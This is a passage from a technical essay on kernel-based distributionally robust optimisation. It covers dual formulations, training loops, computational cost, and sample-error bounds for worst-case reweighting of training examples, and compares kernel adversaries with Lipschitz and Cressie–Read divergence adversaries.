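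*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) derives a similar formula for a different adversary, with $K^{-1}$ where the formula above has $K$. This adversary must keep the reweighted sample within a set distance of the original, measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel distance between distributions. Moving weight between near-identical inputs barely changes that distance, so the adversary can single out the noisy point in a cluster. Staib and Jegelka also assume that the distance limit is small enough for the weights to stay non-negative, and they describe the resulting penalty as non-convex.

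### Sums of bumps need only a sort

Wen and colleagues find the worst weighting by linear programming over the coefficients $a_j$. The programme has a simple structure. Let $\bar k_j$ be the average of bump $j$ over the data, as before, and let $p_j=a_j\bar k_j$ be the share of the total weight that bump $j$ carries. The problem becomes

$$\max_p\ \sum_{j=1}^J p_j\,\tilde\ell_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j p_j=1,\quad 0\le p_j\le B\,\bar k_j,\qquad \tilde\ell_j=\frac{\sum_i k(b_j,x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k(b_j,x_i)}.$$

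Here $\tilde\ell_j$ is a local average of the losses around the centre $b_j$. The adversary ranks the bumps by this smoothed loss and, starting with the highest, gives each one its maximum share until the shares add up to one.

If the top bump has $\bar k_j\ge1/B$, the worst weighting is that bump alone, and the worst risk is the highest smoothed loss. With $B=5$ this requires an average of at least 0.2, which Wen and colleagues' usual bandwidth gives for evenly spread inputs. In the four-point example, the clustered kernel gives smoothed losses of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and a worst risk of 2. If $B$ is at least 4, the identity kernel gives a weight of 4 on the second point and a worst risk of 3.

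Sorting is not enough when the weighted inputs must also match the feature averages of an unlabelled sample from the new population. Each average adds an equality constraint, so the problem requires a linear-programming solver. Wen and colleagues warn against enforcing these constraints exactly, because a small sample may not represent the new population and there may be no weighting that satisfies them all. They suggest penalising violations instead, which keeps the problem convex.

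### The dual for the ball with values between 0 and 1

Here the weights are $h/\alpha$, with $0\le h(x_i)\le1$ and $\|h\|\le R$. Under the standard convention for the norm, $h=K\xi$ on the sample and the norm bound becomes $\xi^\top K\xi\le R^2$. For a fixed threshold $\eta$, the adversary maximises $\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_i h(x_i)(\ell_i-\eta)$.

Each of the two restrictions is easy to handle alone. If only the limits of 0 and 1 applied, the maximum of $\sum_i h_iv_i$ would be $\sum_i(v_i)_+$. If only the norm limit applied, it would be $R\sqrt{v^\top Kv}$, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as above. When both apply, convex duality splits the vector $v$ into two parts, charges one part at each rate, and picks the cheapest split. With $v=\ell-\eta$ and the parts $v+\beta$ and $-\beta$, training against this adversary becomes

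$$\min_{\theta,\eta,\beta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta+\beta_i\big)_+ +\frac{R}{\alpha n}\sqrt{\beta^\top K\beta}\Big\}.$$

This problem is convex in $(\theta,\eta,\beta)$ whenever the losses are convex. No inner maximisation remains, so a single minimisation both trains the model and computes the worst risk.

Unlike this dual, the one Duchi and colleagues print omits the separate term $\eta$, so a large enough $\eta$ would bring its objective to zero. Its last term, $\frac1n\sqrt{R^{-1}\beta^\top K\beta}$, shrinks as $R$ grows, but it should grow because a larger ball makes the adversary stronger. Under their constraint $\xi^\top K\xi/n^2\le R$, the correct last term would be $\frac{\sqrt R}{\alpha}\sqrt{\beta^\top K\beta}$. An implementation needs to fix the convention before radii can be compared.

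The vector $\beta$ shifts loss between examples, and the kernel determines the penalty for each shift. In the four-point example with $\alpha=25\%$, the joint adversary ($\beta=0$) puts weight 4 on the second point and gets a worst risk of 3. Under the clustered kernel, $\beta=(1,-1,0,0)$ has no penalty, since $\beta^\top K\beta=0$. This shift makes both losses in the first cluster equal to 2, which lowers the worst risk to 2. A Gaussian kernel penalises such shifts lightly between close neighbours and more heavily as the points get further apart. As $R$ grows, the penalty for all of these shifts becomes large and $\beta$ goes to zero, which recovers the joint adversary.

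### The training loop

For the forms with an explicit worst weighting, training alternates between computing the weights and updating the model:

1. Compute the Gram matrix $K$ once, since the inputs do not change during training.
2. Compute the loss $\ell_i$ of every example under the current $\theta$.
3. Compute the worst weights. For the centred form, subtract the average loss, multiply by $K$, centre the result, scale it to radius $R$ and add one. If all the losses are equal, set every weight to one.
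4. If any weight is negative, solve the constrained problem instead.
5. Take a step against the weighted gradient $\frac1n\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, treating the weights as constants.
6. Return to step 2 until the worst risk stops falling.

Step 5 treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this when only one weighting attains the maximum, because the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient with that weighting held fixed. If several weightings tie, each gives a subgradient, which is a valid slope at a kink. Wen and colleagues use either these subgradients or bundle methods, which also reuse the slopes from earlier steps.

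To illustrate the loop, suppose 80% of the examples lie in one cluster and have label 0, and 20% lie in a distant cluster and have label 1. The model predicts one number $\theta$ for every example, with squared loss, and the kernel is 1 within clusters and 0 between them. Ordinary training gives $\theta=0.2$. The centred adversary with $R=1$ gives each minority example a weight of 2.13, which raises the minority's share of the total weight to 43%, and training against it moves the model to $\theta=0.43$. The worst risk falls from 0.296 to 0.245, while the average loss rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

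At $R=2$ the solution is $\theta=0.5$, where both groups have the same loss and the objective has a kink. A learner that refits completely after each reweighting never reaches this solution. The first weighting moves the model to 0.65, where the majority has the higher loss. The next weighting (with the constraint against negative weights) puts all the weight on the majority and moves the model to 0, and the cycle repeats. Small steps avoid this cycle, but they must shrink over time or the model will keep jumping across the kink.

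Mini-batches cause a different problem, because the worst weighting for 100 random examples adapts to the noise in those examples. If the losses have standard deviation 1 and no relation to the inputs, the excess at $R=5$ can average as much as 0.5 in a batch of 100, compared with 0.05 on a full sample of 10,000. It is safer to keep one weight function for the whole dataset and update it gradually from batch to batch. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), which defines sets of distributions through kernels, proposes a stochastic functional gradient algorithm to make its method usable on larger learning tasks.

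*Adversarial Regression with Doubly Non-negative Weighting Matrices* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar loop with an adversary that perturbs the Gram matrix itself. The setting is local regression, which weights each training example by its kernel similarity to a query point. The adversary may choose any positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries that lies within a set divergence of the original. Finding the worst matrix reduces to a search over one number, and the solution satisfies the non-negativity constraint automatically. However, nothing fixes the total weight. Expanding the solution as a power series shows that no weight falls below its original value, so part of the increase in the loss comes from scaling up the weights, and the weights are not a density ratio.

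### Cost and approximations

The Gram matrix has $n^2$ entries. In double precision it takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 examples and 80 gigabytes for 100,000.

| Adversary | Work for each model update |
|---|---|
| Centred form, formula | One product with $K$, about $n^2$ operations |
| Centred form, $D$ random features | About $nD$ operations |
| Sum of $J$ bumps | About $nJ$ operations and a sort |
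| Centred form with non-negative weights | A convex problem in $n$ variables, up to about $n^3$ operations |
| Values between 0 and 1, dual | About $n^2$ operations, with $n$ extra variables to train |

When the model is a large neural network, multiplying by $K$ often adds little computation. With 10,000 examples, the product takes about $10^8$ operations, whereas computing the gradients of a million-parameter network on the same examples takes at least $10^{10}$. The constrained problems are a more serious obstacle. Duchi and colleagues' alternative adversary, which limits how fast the weights may change with distance, requires even more computation because its dual has a variable for every pair of examples.

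Work on Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a process that can be tested only a few times, faces the same obstacle. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) solves a constrained problem over a maximum-mean-discrepancy ball at every step, and the size of that problem limits the method to fairly small sets of possible conditions. *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022) replaces the ball with divergences that have closed-form solutions and reports significantly less computation per iteration. But those divergences depend only on the density ratio, so in learning problems the adversary again ignores which inputs are similar.

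Low-rank approximations replace $K$ with $ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ has $n$ rows and far fewer columns. The excess risk becomes $\frac Rn\|Z^\top(\ell-\bar\ell\mathbf 1)\|$, which can be computed without storing $K$. For the Gaussian kernel, the columns of $Z$ can be random Fourier features $\sqrt{2/D}\cos(\omega_j^\top x+b_j)$, with frequencies $\omega_j$ drawn from a normal distribution and phases $b_j$ from a uniform one. With $D=1{,}000$ columns, $Z$ takes 0.8 gigabytes for 100,000 examples, and a typical kernel value is off by about 0.03. Random features remain a standard tool for large kernel problems, and *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) applies them to regression in which each input is a whole distribution.

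The Nyström method instead picks $m$ of the data points as landmarks and builds every weight function from kernel functions centred at them. The approximate matrix never exceeds $K$ in the positive semidefinite order, so the formula can only understate the excess risk, whereas random features can err in either direction. The main danger is that a small group contains no landmark, because an adversary with a narrow kernel can then barely give that group any separate weight. If a group makes up 1% of the data, 100 random landmarks miss it 37% of the time, and 500 miss it less than 1% of the time. Wide Gaussian kernels need few landmarks because most eigenvalues of their Gram matrices are close to zero.

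### When the learner's loss is not convex

With convex losses and non-negative weights, the worst risk is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex in $\theta$. The training loop then approaches the global minimum if its step sizes decrease suitably. Wen and colleagues also show that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its choice alone.

When the learner is a neural network, the adversary's problem is no harder than before, because it involves only the current losses. The formula, the sort and the constrained problems still solve it exactly. The learner, however, may end up in a poor local solution. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) notes that finding the global solution of such games is NP-hard in general. It then analyses the loop above, which repeatedly finds a weighting within $\epsilon$ of the best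 and takes a gradient step. If the weighted loss is smooth with a bounded slope, the loop gets close to a nearly stationary point of the worst risk, meaning one where the slope is close to zero.

After $T$ steps, the bound on the squared slope is the sum of a term that falls as $1/\sqrt T$ and a term proportional to the optimisation gap $\epsilon$. An exact formula for the worst weighting removes the second term, and halving the bound on the slope then takes 16 times as many steps. A neural adversary has no comparable guarantee, because its own training can also get stuck.

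The worst risk can have kinks even when every loss is smooth, so its gradient may not exist everywhere. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) proves that if the adversary's set is convex and bounded and the weighted loss is weakly convex, the worst risk is also weakly convex, meaning that adding a multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex. The guarantees are stated in terms of the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the worst risk. Penalising the adversary's norm, as Yang and colleagues do, gives the adversary a unique best response and removes the kinks.

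Recent work makes these methods faster. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex--(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) updates both players in a single loop, which would suit a kernel adversary whose constrained problem takes too long to solve at every step. Its guarantees, like those of earlier methods, concern stationary points, either of the worst risk or of the game between the two players.

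The adversary's reweighting may also make no difference when the learner is flexible. When Wen and colleagues replaced their linear model with a Gaussian-kernel model, the difference in worst-case risk between ordinary and robust training was no longer statistically significant on any of their datasets. Once a model fits every training example with zero loss, every weighting gives the same risk and the formula's excess is zero, regardless of how the model performs on new data. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that a broad class of reweighting methods, including distributionally robust training, does not improve on ordinary training for overparameterised linear models and very wide networks. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the average fit to the training data significantly worse.

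## Bounding the error of an estimated worst risk

We want the worst risk in the population, but a program computes the worst risk on a finite sample. For a kernel ball of fixed radius, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and a short proof gives the constant. This result covers only estimation error. The main objection to kernel adversaries concerns whether the ball contains the shifts we care about, which the result does not address.

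### The bound for a fixed model

Fix a model before drawing the sample. Suppose its losses lie between 0 and $M$, and the kernel satisfies $k(x,x)\le\kappa^2$ at every input ($\kappa=1$ for a Gaussian kernel). The bound compares the largest weighted loss over the ball in the population with the same quantity on the sample:

$$S=\sup_{\|f\|\le R}\mathbb E[f(X)\,\ell(X,Y)],\qquad \hat S=\sup_{\|f\|\le R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\,\ell_i.$$

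With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat S-S|\le\frac{RM\kappa\,\big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first step of the proof is to write both suprema as norms. The reproducing property gives $\mathbb E[f(X)\ell]=\langle f,m\rangle$, where $m=\mathbb E[\ell\,k(\cdot,X)]$ is the average of the kernel functions, each multiplied by its loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $S=R\|m\|$. The same argument on the sample gives $\hat S=R\|\hat m\|$, where $\hat m=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$. By the triangle inequality, $S$ and $\hat S$ differ by at most $R\,D$, where $D=\|\hat m-m\|$.

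The next step bounds the mean of $D$. The function $\hat m$ is an average of $n$ independent terms, each with mean $m$ and norm at most $M\kappa$. Because the terms are independent, the cross terms in the squared norm vanish on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb E[D^2]=\frac1n\big(\mathbb E[\ell^2k(X,X)]-\|m\|^2\big)\le\frac{M^2\kappa^2}{n}.$$

The mean of $D$ is therefore at most $M\kappa/\sqrt n$.

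The last step is to show that $D$ is rarely far above its mean. Replacing one example changes $\hat m$, and so $D$, by at most $c=2M\kappa/n$. By McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, $D$ exceeds its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $\exp(-2t^2/(nc^2))$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $t=M\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Adding $t$ to the mean and multiplying by $R$ completes the proof.

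For $R=2$, $M=\kappa=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $2\times(1+2.45)/100\approx0.069$. Halving it takes four times as much data. If the kernel never takes negative values, replacing one example changes $D$ by at most $\sqrt2M\kappa/n$, and the bound falls to 0.055.

The same bound holds if the adversary may use only some functions in the ball, as long as the restriction does not depend on the sample. For each function, the two averages differ by at most $RD$, so their largest values over any fixed set of functions also differ by at most $RD$. In the form where $h$ takes values between 0 and 1, the weight is $h/\alpha$, so the error bound must also be divided by the minimum share $\alpha$. At $\alpha=15\%$, the bound rises from 0.069 to 0.46, which is of little use for losses between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 850,000 examples.

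### Too high or too low

For a model fixed in advance, the computed worst risk is much more likely to be too high than too low. Let $f^\star$ be the function that attains the population value $S$. The adversary can also use $f^\star$ on the sample, so $\hat S$ is at least the sample average of $f^\star\ell$. Since $f^\star$ does not depend on the sample, this is an average of independent bounded terms. With a Gaussian kernel, $f^\star$ is non-negative, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\hat S$ falls short of $S$ by at most $RM\kappa\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 0.024 in the example.

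The only property of kernels this argument uses is that they bound the weights, so it also holds for an adversary that may choose any weight up to $1/\alpha$. A very rich class can instead make the estimate too high, as in the earlier regression example, where the computed value settles near 1.89 although the true worst risk is 1.16. Restricting the adversary to a kernel ball therefore mainly prevents overestimates and the damage they do in training.

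Training on the same sample removes this one-sided protection, because the learner picks a model whose computed worst risk is low, possibly by chance. Training on one part of the data and recomputing the worst weighting on the held-out part restores the protection, because the fixed-model bound applies there. Comparing several models on the held-out part requires dividing $\delta$ by the number of models. For 20 models, this raises the two-sided bound from 0.069 to 0.089.

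### All models at once

A bound for training has to hold for every model the learner might choose. For any $\theta$, the error in the worst risk is at most the largest error over all products $f(x)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$ of a weight function and a loss function. Write $\mathcal F$ for the kernel ball, $\mathcal L$ for the set of loss functions, and $\mathfrak R_n$ for Rademacher complexity averaged over samples. The standard symmetrisation argument compares the sample with an imaginary second one and swaps examples between them at random, which introduces the random signs. Together with McDiarmid's inequality, it gives

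$$\sup_\theta|\hat S(\theta)-S(\theta)|\le2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F\cdot\mathcal L)+RM\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

To separate the adversary from the learner, scale both factors to lie between $-1$ and 1, with $u=f/(R\kappa)$ and $v=\ell/M$, and write

$$uv=\tfrac14\big[(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2\big].$$

Talagrand's contraction inequality shows that applying a function with slope at most $\rho$ multiplies the complexity of a class by at most $\rho$. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, apply the inequality to powers, which have unlimited slope on the whole line but not on a bounded range. The square has slope at most 4 between $-2$ and 2, so the complexity of the products $uv$ is at most twice the sum of the complexities of $u$ and $v$. In the original units,

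$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F\cdot\mathcal L)\le2M\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+2R\kappa\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal L),$$

and since $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\le R\kappa/\sqrt n$, the uniform bound is

$$R\kappa\left[\frac{M\big(4+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\big)}{\sqrt n}+4\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal L)\right].$$

Consider a linear classifier whose inputs and coefficient vector have norm at most 1, trained with half the hinge loss, $\frac12\max(0,1-ys)$ for a score $s$ and a label $y=\pm1$. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and their complexity is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$. With the other numbers as before, the uniform bound is about 0.17. The learner that minimises the computed value then has a population value within 0.34 of the best achievable.

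The radius multiplies the learner's complexity as well as the adversary's, so a stronger adversary makes a flexible model harder to certify. If a network can produce any combination of the losses 0 and $M$ across the training inputs, its complexity is $M/2$ and the bound exceeds $2RM\kappa$, which is too large to be useful. In that case, a held-out sample is the only practical option.

The product argument assumes that the adversary's class stays the same when the model changes, so it does not cover the adversary of Yang and colleagues, which weights examples by the rank of the model's own prediction. They prove a uniform error bound of order $(1+\lambda)\sqrt{V/n}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adversary and $V$ is the pseudo-dimension of the model class, a measure of its capacity. Their theorem requires finite fourth moments instead of bounded losses. It also assumes a limit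 on the complexity of a second class of functions, built from the models and their errors, and this limit must be verified separately for each model class.

### Constraints enforced only on the sample

A program can enforce the mean-one condition only for the sample average, and it can enforce positivity only at the data points, so the sample adversary chooses from a slightly different set than the population adversary.

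Checking that weightings are non-negative at the data points alone can make the computed worst risk too high but never too low. Any function that is non-negative everywhere passes this weaker check, so the check can only enlarge the set of weightings over which the risk is maximised.

The addition is small on average, even in high dimension. Let $f$ be a function in the ball that is non-negative at every data point. Its negative part is zero on the sample, and taking the negative part has slope at most 1, so the contraction inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the population mean of the negative part is at most

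$$\frac{2R\kappa}{\sqrt n}+R\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

or 0.064 in the running example. Replacing the negative values by zero therefore changes the weighted loss by at most $0.064M$. After rescaling, the result is the density ratio of a real population, although that ratio may lie outside the ball.

The mean-one condition can cause errors in both directions. Suppose the population's worst weighting has sample mean $1+e$, where $e$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $e$ is positive, dividing the weights by $1+e$ makes them valid on the sample and lowers the weighted loss by roughly $eM$ at most. If $e$ is negative, the weights must increase. A class with a free constant term, such as the centred form, can add $|e|$ to every weight. Other classes need a function whose mean exceeds one by a margin $s$, and mixing in a share of about $|e|/s$ of that function corrects the mean. The smaller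 the margin, the more the estimate can understate the worst risk. With no margin, there may be no valid weighting on the sample even though one exists for the population.

The centred form has a further error because it subtracts sample averages instead of population averages. This error equals the product of the error in the average loss and the error in the average bump, so it is of order $1/n$. With $R=2$ and 10,000 examples, it is typically 0.0001 or less. The centred form also adds the adversary's excess to the average loss, which has its own error of order $M/\sqrt n$.

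Wen and colleagues handle the mean-one condition with an asymptotic theorem. It assumes that the sets of models and of weight coefficients are closed, convex and bounded, and that the weights and losses are bounded and continuous. It also assumes that some coefficients in the relative interior of their allowed set give weights with a population mean of exactly one, which provides the margin. Under these conditions, the computed worst risk of each model converges in probability to its population value. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover the constraints that match feature averages in a new population. It also assumes the bumps are fixed, whereas the experiments centre them on the training inputs.

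The kernel bound gives a rate and holds even when the centres depend on the sample. A sum of Gaussian bumps $\sum_ja_jk(b_j,\cdot)$ with non-negative coefficients has norm at most $\sum_ja_j$, wherever the centres are. The mean-one condition limits the sum of the coefficients to $1/\min_j\bar k_j$, where $\bar k_j$ is the average of bump $j$ over the data. The class therefore lies inside a kernel ball of that radius.

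Wen and colleagues' toy experiment uses 500 inputs spread uniformly over an interval of length 3.5 and trains on 450 of them in each fold. At their widest bandwidth, about 1.1, the radius is about 2.6 and the fixed-model bound is $0.42M$. At their narrowest, 0.02, the radius is at least 70 and the bound exceeds $11M$. The theory therefore gives no reason to trust the computed value at the narrow end, even though the theorem guarantees eventual convergence.

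### How dimension and bandwidth return

The number of inputs and the bandwidth do not appear in the bound, because a Gaussian bump has norm 1 whatever their values. They still affect it indirectly, because the radius needed to represent a given shift depends on them.

For standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions and the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2)$, every function in the kernel's space satisfies

$$\mathbb E[f(X)^2]\le2^{-d}\,\|f\|^2.$$

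The factor $2^{-d}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the operator that averages a function against the kernel. In the centred form, the variance of the weights is at most $\mathbb E[f(X)^2]$. Weights with variance 1, as in the earlier example where the share of patients over 60 rises from 20% to 60%, therefore need a radius of at least $2^{d/2}$. The table shows the effect on the fixed-model bound, with $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

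| Inputs | Smallest radius for weights with variance 1 | Bound with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.049 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.069 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 0.20 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.1 | 4.9 million |

Each extra input doubles the required sample. A sharper proof would not help much, because in high dimension the bumps at different data points are nearly orthogonal, and the distance between $\hat m$ and $m$ is close to the bound when losses are large. Weighting on a single summary of the inputs, such as the model's prediction, avoids the growth in the radius.

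A wider bandwidth lowers the minimum radius. With ten inputs, raising the bandwidth from 1 to about 3.2 reduces the radius from 32 to 2.2. However, a function that rises by 1 between two inputs 0.1 apart then needs a norm of 22 instead of 7. With a single input, narrowing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.1 raises the minimum radius for weights with variance 1 from 1.4 to 3.8. No bandwidth keeps both the radius and the norm small for every shift, so choosing one means guessing which shifts are likely.

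This is consistent with a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, who kept the sample at 5,000 examples and raised the number of inputs from 2 to 50. The kernel adversary's results worsened less than those of adversaries whose weights may change only at a limited rate with distance, but its excess risk was higher overall. Low sensitivity to dimension would be expected if estimation error is controlled and the shifts that matter lie outside the class.

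### Which subpopulations have a guarantee

Take a subpopulation $Q$ that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, and let $h_Q=\alpha\,dQ/dP$ be its density ratio scaled by $\alpha$. This function lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $\alpha$. If its norm is at most $R$, the adversary can choose it, and for every value of the multiplier $\eta$ in the dual formula,

$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E[h_Q(X)(\ell-\eta)]+\eta=\mathbb E_Q[\ell].$$

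The adversary's best choice does at least as well at every $\eta$, so the population worst risk is at least the expected loss on $Q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\le\text{computed worst risk}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation gap}.$$

This holds for all such subpopulations at once, and nobody has to name them. The optimisation gap is zero when the program finds the exact worst weighting.

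Duchi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an adversary whose weights must be Lipschitz, a relatively easy condition to interpret, meaning that the weights change at a limited rate with distance. If the log densities of $P$ and $Q$ both change at a rate of at most $L$, the log of their ratio changes at a rate of at most $2L$. The ratio itself never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so it changes at a rate of at most $2L/\alpha$. The norm in a kernel's space has no equally simple rule, and a harmless-looking shift can have an infinite norm, as in the mean-shift example.

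A weaker guarantee still holds for a subpopulation $Q$ just outside the class. If the adversary can produce a population $Q'$ close to $Q$, the loss on $Q$ exceeds the worst risk by at most $M$ times the total variation distance between $Q$ and $Q'$, which is half the mean absolute difference of their density ratios. This term is the approximation error. Its size cannot be determined from the sample because it depends on a population nobody has observed.

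The guarantee also assumes that labels depend on the inputs in the same way in every group. Duchi and colleagues relax this by assuming that knowing an unrecorded variable, such as income, would change the expected loss at any input by at most $\delta_c$. Adding $\delta_c$ to the right-hand side extends the guarantee to groups that differ in that variable. The value of $\delta_c$ has to come from outside the data. *Learning Weighted Representations for Generalization Across Designs* (Johansson, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the loss is smooth, instead of the weights, and bounds the extra risk by the loss's norm times the maximum mean discrepancy between the populations.

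### The objection about latent subpopulations

Duchi and colleagues write that worst-case weights from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space "provide no guarantees (even asymptotically) for latent subpopulations". They reason that a restricted adversary gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case subpopulation risk, so some group's risk may be higher. More data only make the estimate of that lower bound more precise.

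This is correct for a fixed kernel and radius. In response, Duchi and colleagues replace the subpopulation risk with a larger quantity, based on a higher moment of the conditional risk $\mu(x)$, which they can estimate if $\mu$ is smooth. Their upper bound assumes smoothness of the model's errors rather than of the shift, and it covers every sufficiently large subpopulation, however irregular.

A kernel adversary can also meet the objection if its radius $R$ grows with the sample size $n$. This requires a universal kernel, whose functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to any accuracy. Gaussian, Laplace and Matérn kernels are universal, but linear kernels are not. The worst subpopulation's weights jump between zero and their maximum where $\mu(x)$ crosses $\eta$. A continuous function can approximate this jump with small average error, and a function in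 the kernel's space can approximate the continuous one while staying between 0 and 1. The approximation error therefore goes to zero as $R$ grows. The estimation error is proportional to $R/\sqrt n$, so it also goes to zero if $R$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The computed worst risk of a fixed model then converges to its true worst-case subpopulation risk, which covers every group above the minimum share. Functions that are negative between data points don't prevent this convergence, because the comparison is now with all functions between 0 and 1, and the weights can be clipped to that range.

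The words "even asymptotically" are therefore too strong for an adversary that grows with the data. The argument lacks a rate that holds without further assumptions, and the rate depends heavily on the kernel. With one input and a Laplace kernel of bandwidth one, a function that falls from 1 to 0 over a narrow width $b$ needs a norm of about $1/\sqrt{2b}$. Blurring the edge lowers the worst risk only slightly, because inputs near the edge have conditional risk close to $\eta$. If $\mu$ crosses $\eta$ at a steady slope, the reduction is proportional to $b^2$, or equivalently to $1/R^4$. Balancing this against $R/\sqrt n$ gives a radius $R$ that grows as $n^{1/10}$ and a total error of order $n^{-2/5}$, not much slower than $n^{-1/2}$. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, the norm grows faster than any power of $1/b$, so the edge sharpens extremely slowly as data accumulate.

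In the earlier regression problem, a very smooth adversary comes close to the true worst risk. For the line with $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=15\%$, the worst risk over all input-only weightings is 1.159, and the worst weighting drops abruptly to zero at $x=-0.4$. Suppose instead that $h$ falls linearly from 1 to 0 between $-0.6$ and $-0.2$, and that the remaining weight rises gradually across the right-hand side, where all inputs are equally hard. The weighted loss is then 1.146, which is 0.013 below the worst risk, and $h$ has a norm of only 1.4 under the Laplace kernel. The estimation bound for the same radius, with 10,000 examples and losses capped at 1, is 0.33, so estimation is the larger concern here.

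This makes the poor result for kernels in Duchi and colleagues' one-dimensional simulation harder to explain. The sharp edge of the worst subpopulation is not enough to explain it, because a smooth approximation is nearly as good, at least for this model. Duchi and colleagues measured trained models, which may behave differently, and searched a limited range of settings, so their simulation is weak evidence of a fundamental limit.

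The objection is much stronger with many inputs, because the radius needed to cover even a moderate shift can grow exponentially with dimension. A radius small enough to keep estimation error low may then exclude most groups of interest. An asymptotic guarantee is of little help with, for example, 10,000 patients and 40 measurements on each.

### Rates for adversaries limited by a divergence

Adversaries without a kernel can also have worst risks that are easy to estimate. Recent work concentrates on the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which limit the $k$-th moment of the density ratio $r$ for some $k>1$:

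$$\frac{\mathbb E[r^k]-1}{k(k-1)}\le\rho.$$

At $k=2$ this caps the variance of the weights at $2\rho$. Smaller values of $k$ let the adversary put very large weights on rare examples. As $k \to \infty$, the constraint approaches a cap on the density ratio, as in the subpopulation problem.

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) summarises Duchi and Namkoong's earlier result that, for bounded losses, the estimation error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ and as $n^{-1/k_\star}$ for smaller $k$, where $k_\star=k/(k-1)$, and that no method can improve on these exponents. Duchi and Namkoong also give a bound that holds for every model in a class at once, which depends on how many functions are needed to approximate every loss function at every point. That number can be infinite even for simple classes.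 For example, two different intervals used as classifiers disagree at some input, where their losses differ by 1, so no finite set of functions can closely approximate the losses of all intervals.

Zhou and Liu use Rademacher complexity for such cases and obtain an excess risk of order $n^{-1/(2k_\star)}$. The rate is slower because the dual formula takes the $k_\star$-th root of an average. Their proof bounds the error in the average by a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ and then takes the root of that bound. The table shows how much this slows the rate.

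| Order $k$ | Best possible rate | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error | Rate of Zhou and Liu | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times | $n^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| 4 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | $n^{-3/8}$ | about 460 times |

For classification with a loss of one per error, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the slower rate is unnecessary. They cover every class with finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst risk, a learner needs a number of examples of order

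$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max(k_\star,2)}}\Big\}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a matching lower bound. At $k=2$, this replaces an earlier upper bound that grew as $1/\varepsilon^4$ with one that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The formula also returns to the ordinary one as $\rho$ goes to zero, whereas the earlier bounds became infinite.

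The proof uses the fact that the worst risk depends only on the error rate $p$. At $k=2$ the worst risk is $p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$, capped at one. This function is very steep near zero, so a small mistake in estimating a low error rate causes a large error in the worst risk. With $\rho=0.5$, a classifier that makes no errors on the sample but errs on 0.25% of the population has an estimated worst risk of zero and a true worst risk of 5.2%. The adversary reaches 5.2% by giving the errors a weight of 21. A kernel ball limits the weight at every input, so at a fixed radius it rules out such amplification.

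The problem gets worse as $k$ approaches 1 and the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $\rho=0.5$, an error rate of one in a million gives a worst risk of about 5% under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with 0.1% at $k=2$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the rate for this case open and suggest that the required sample may grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$.

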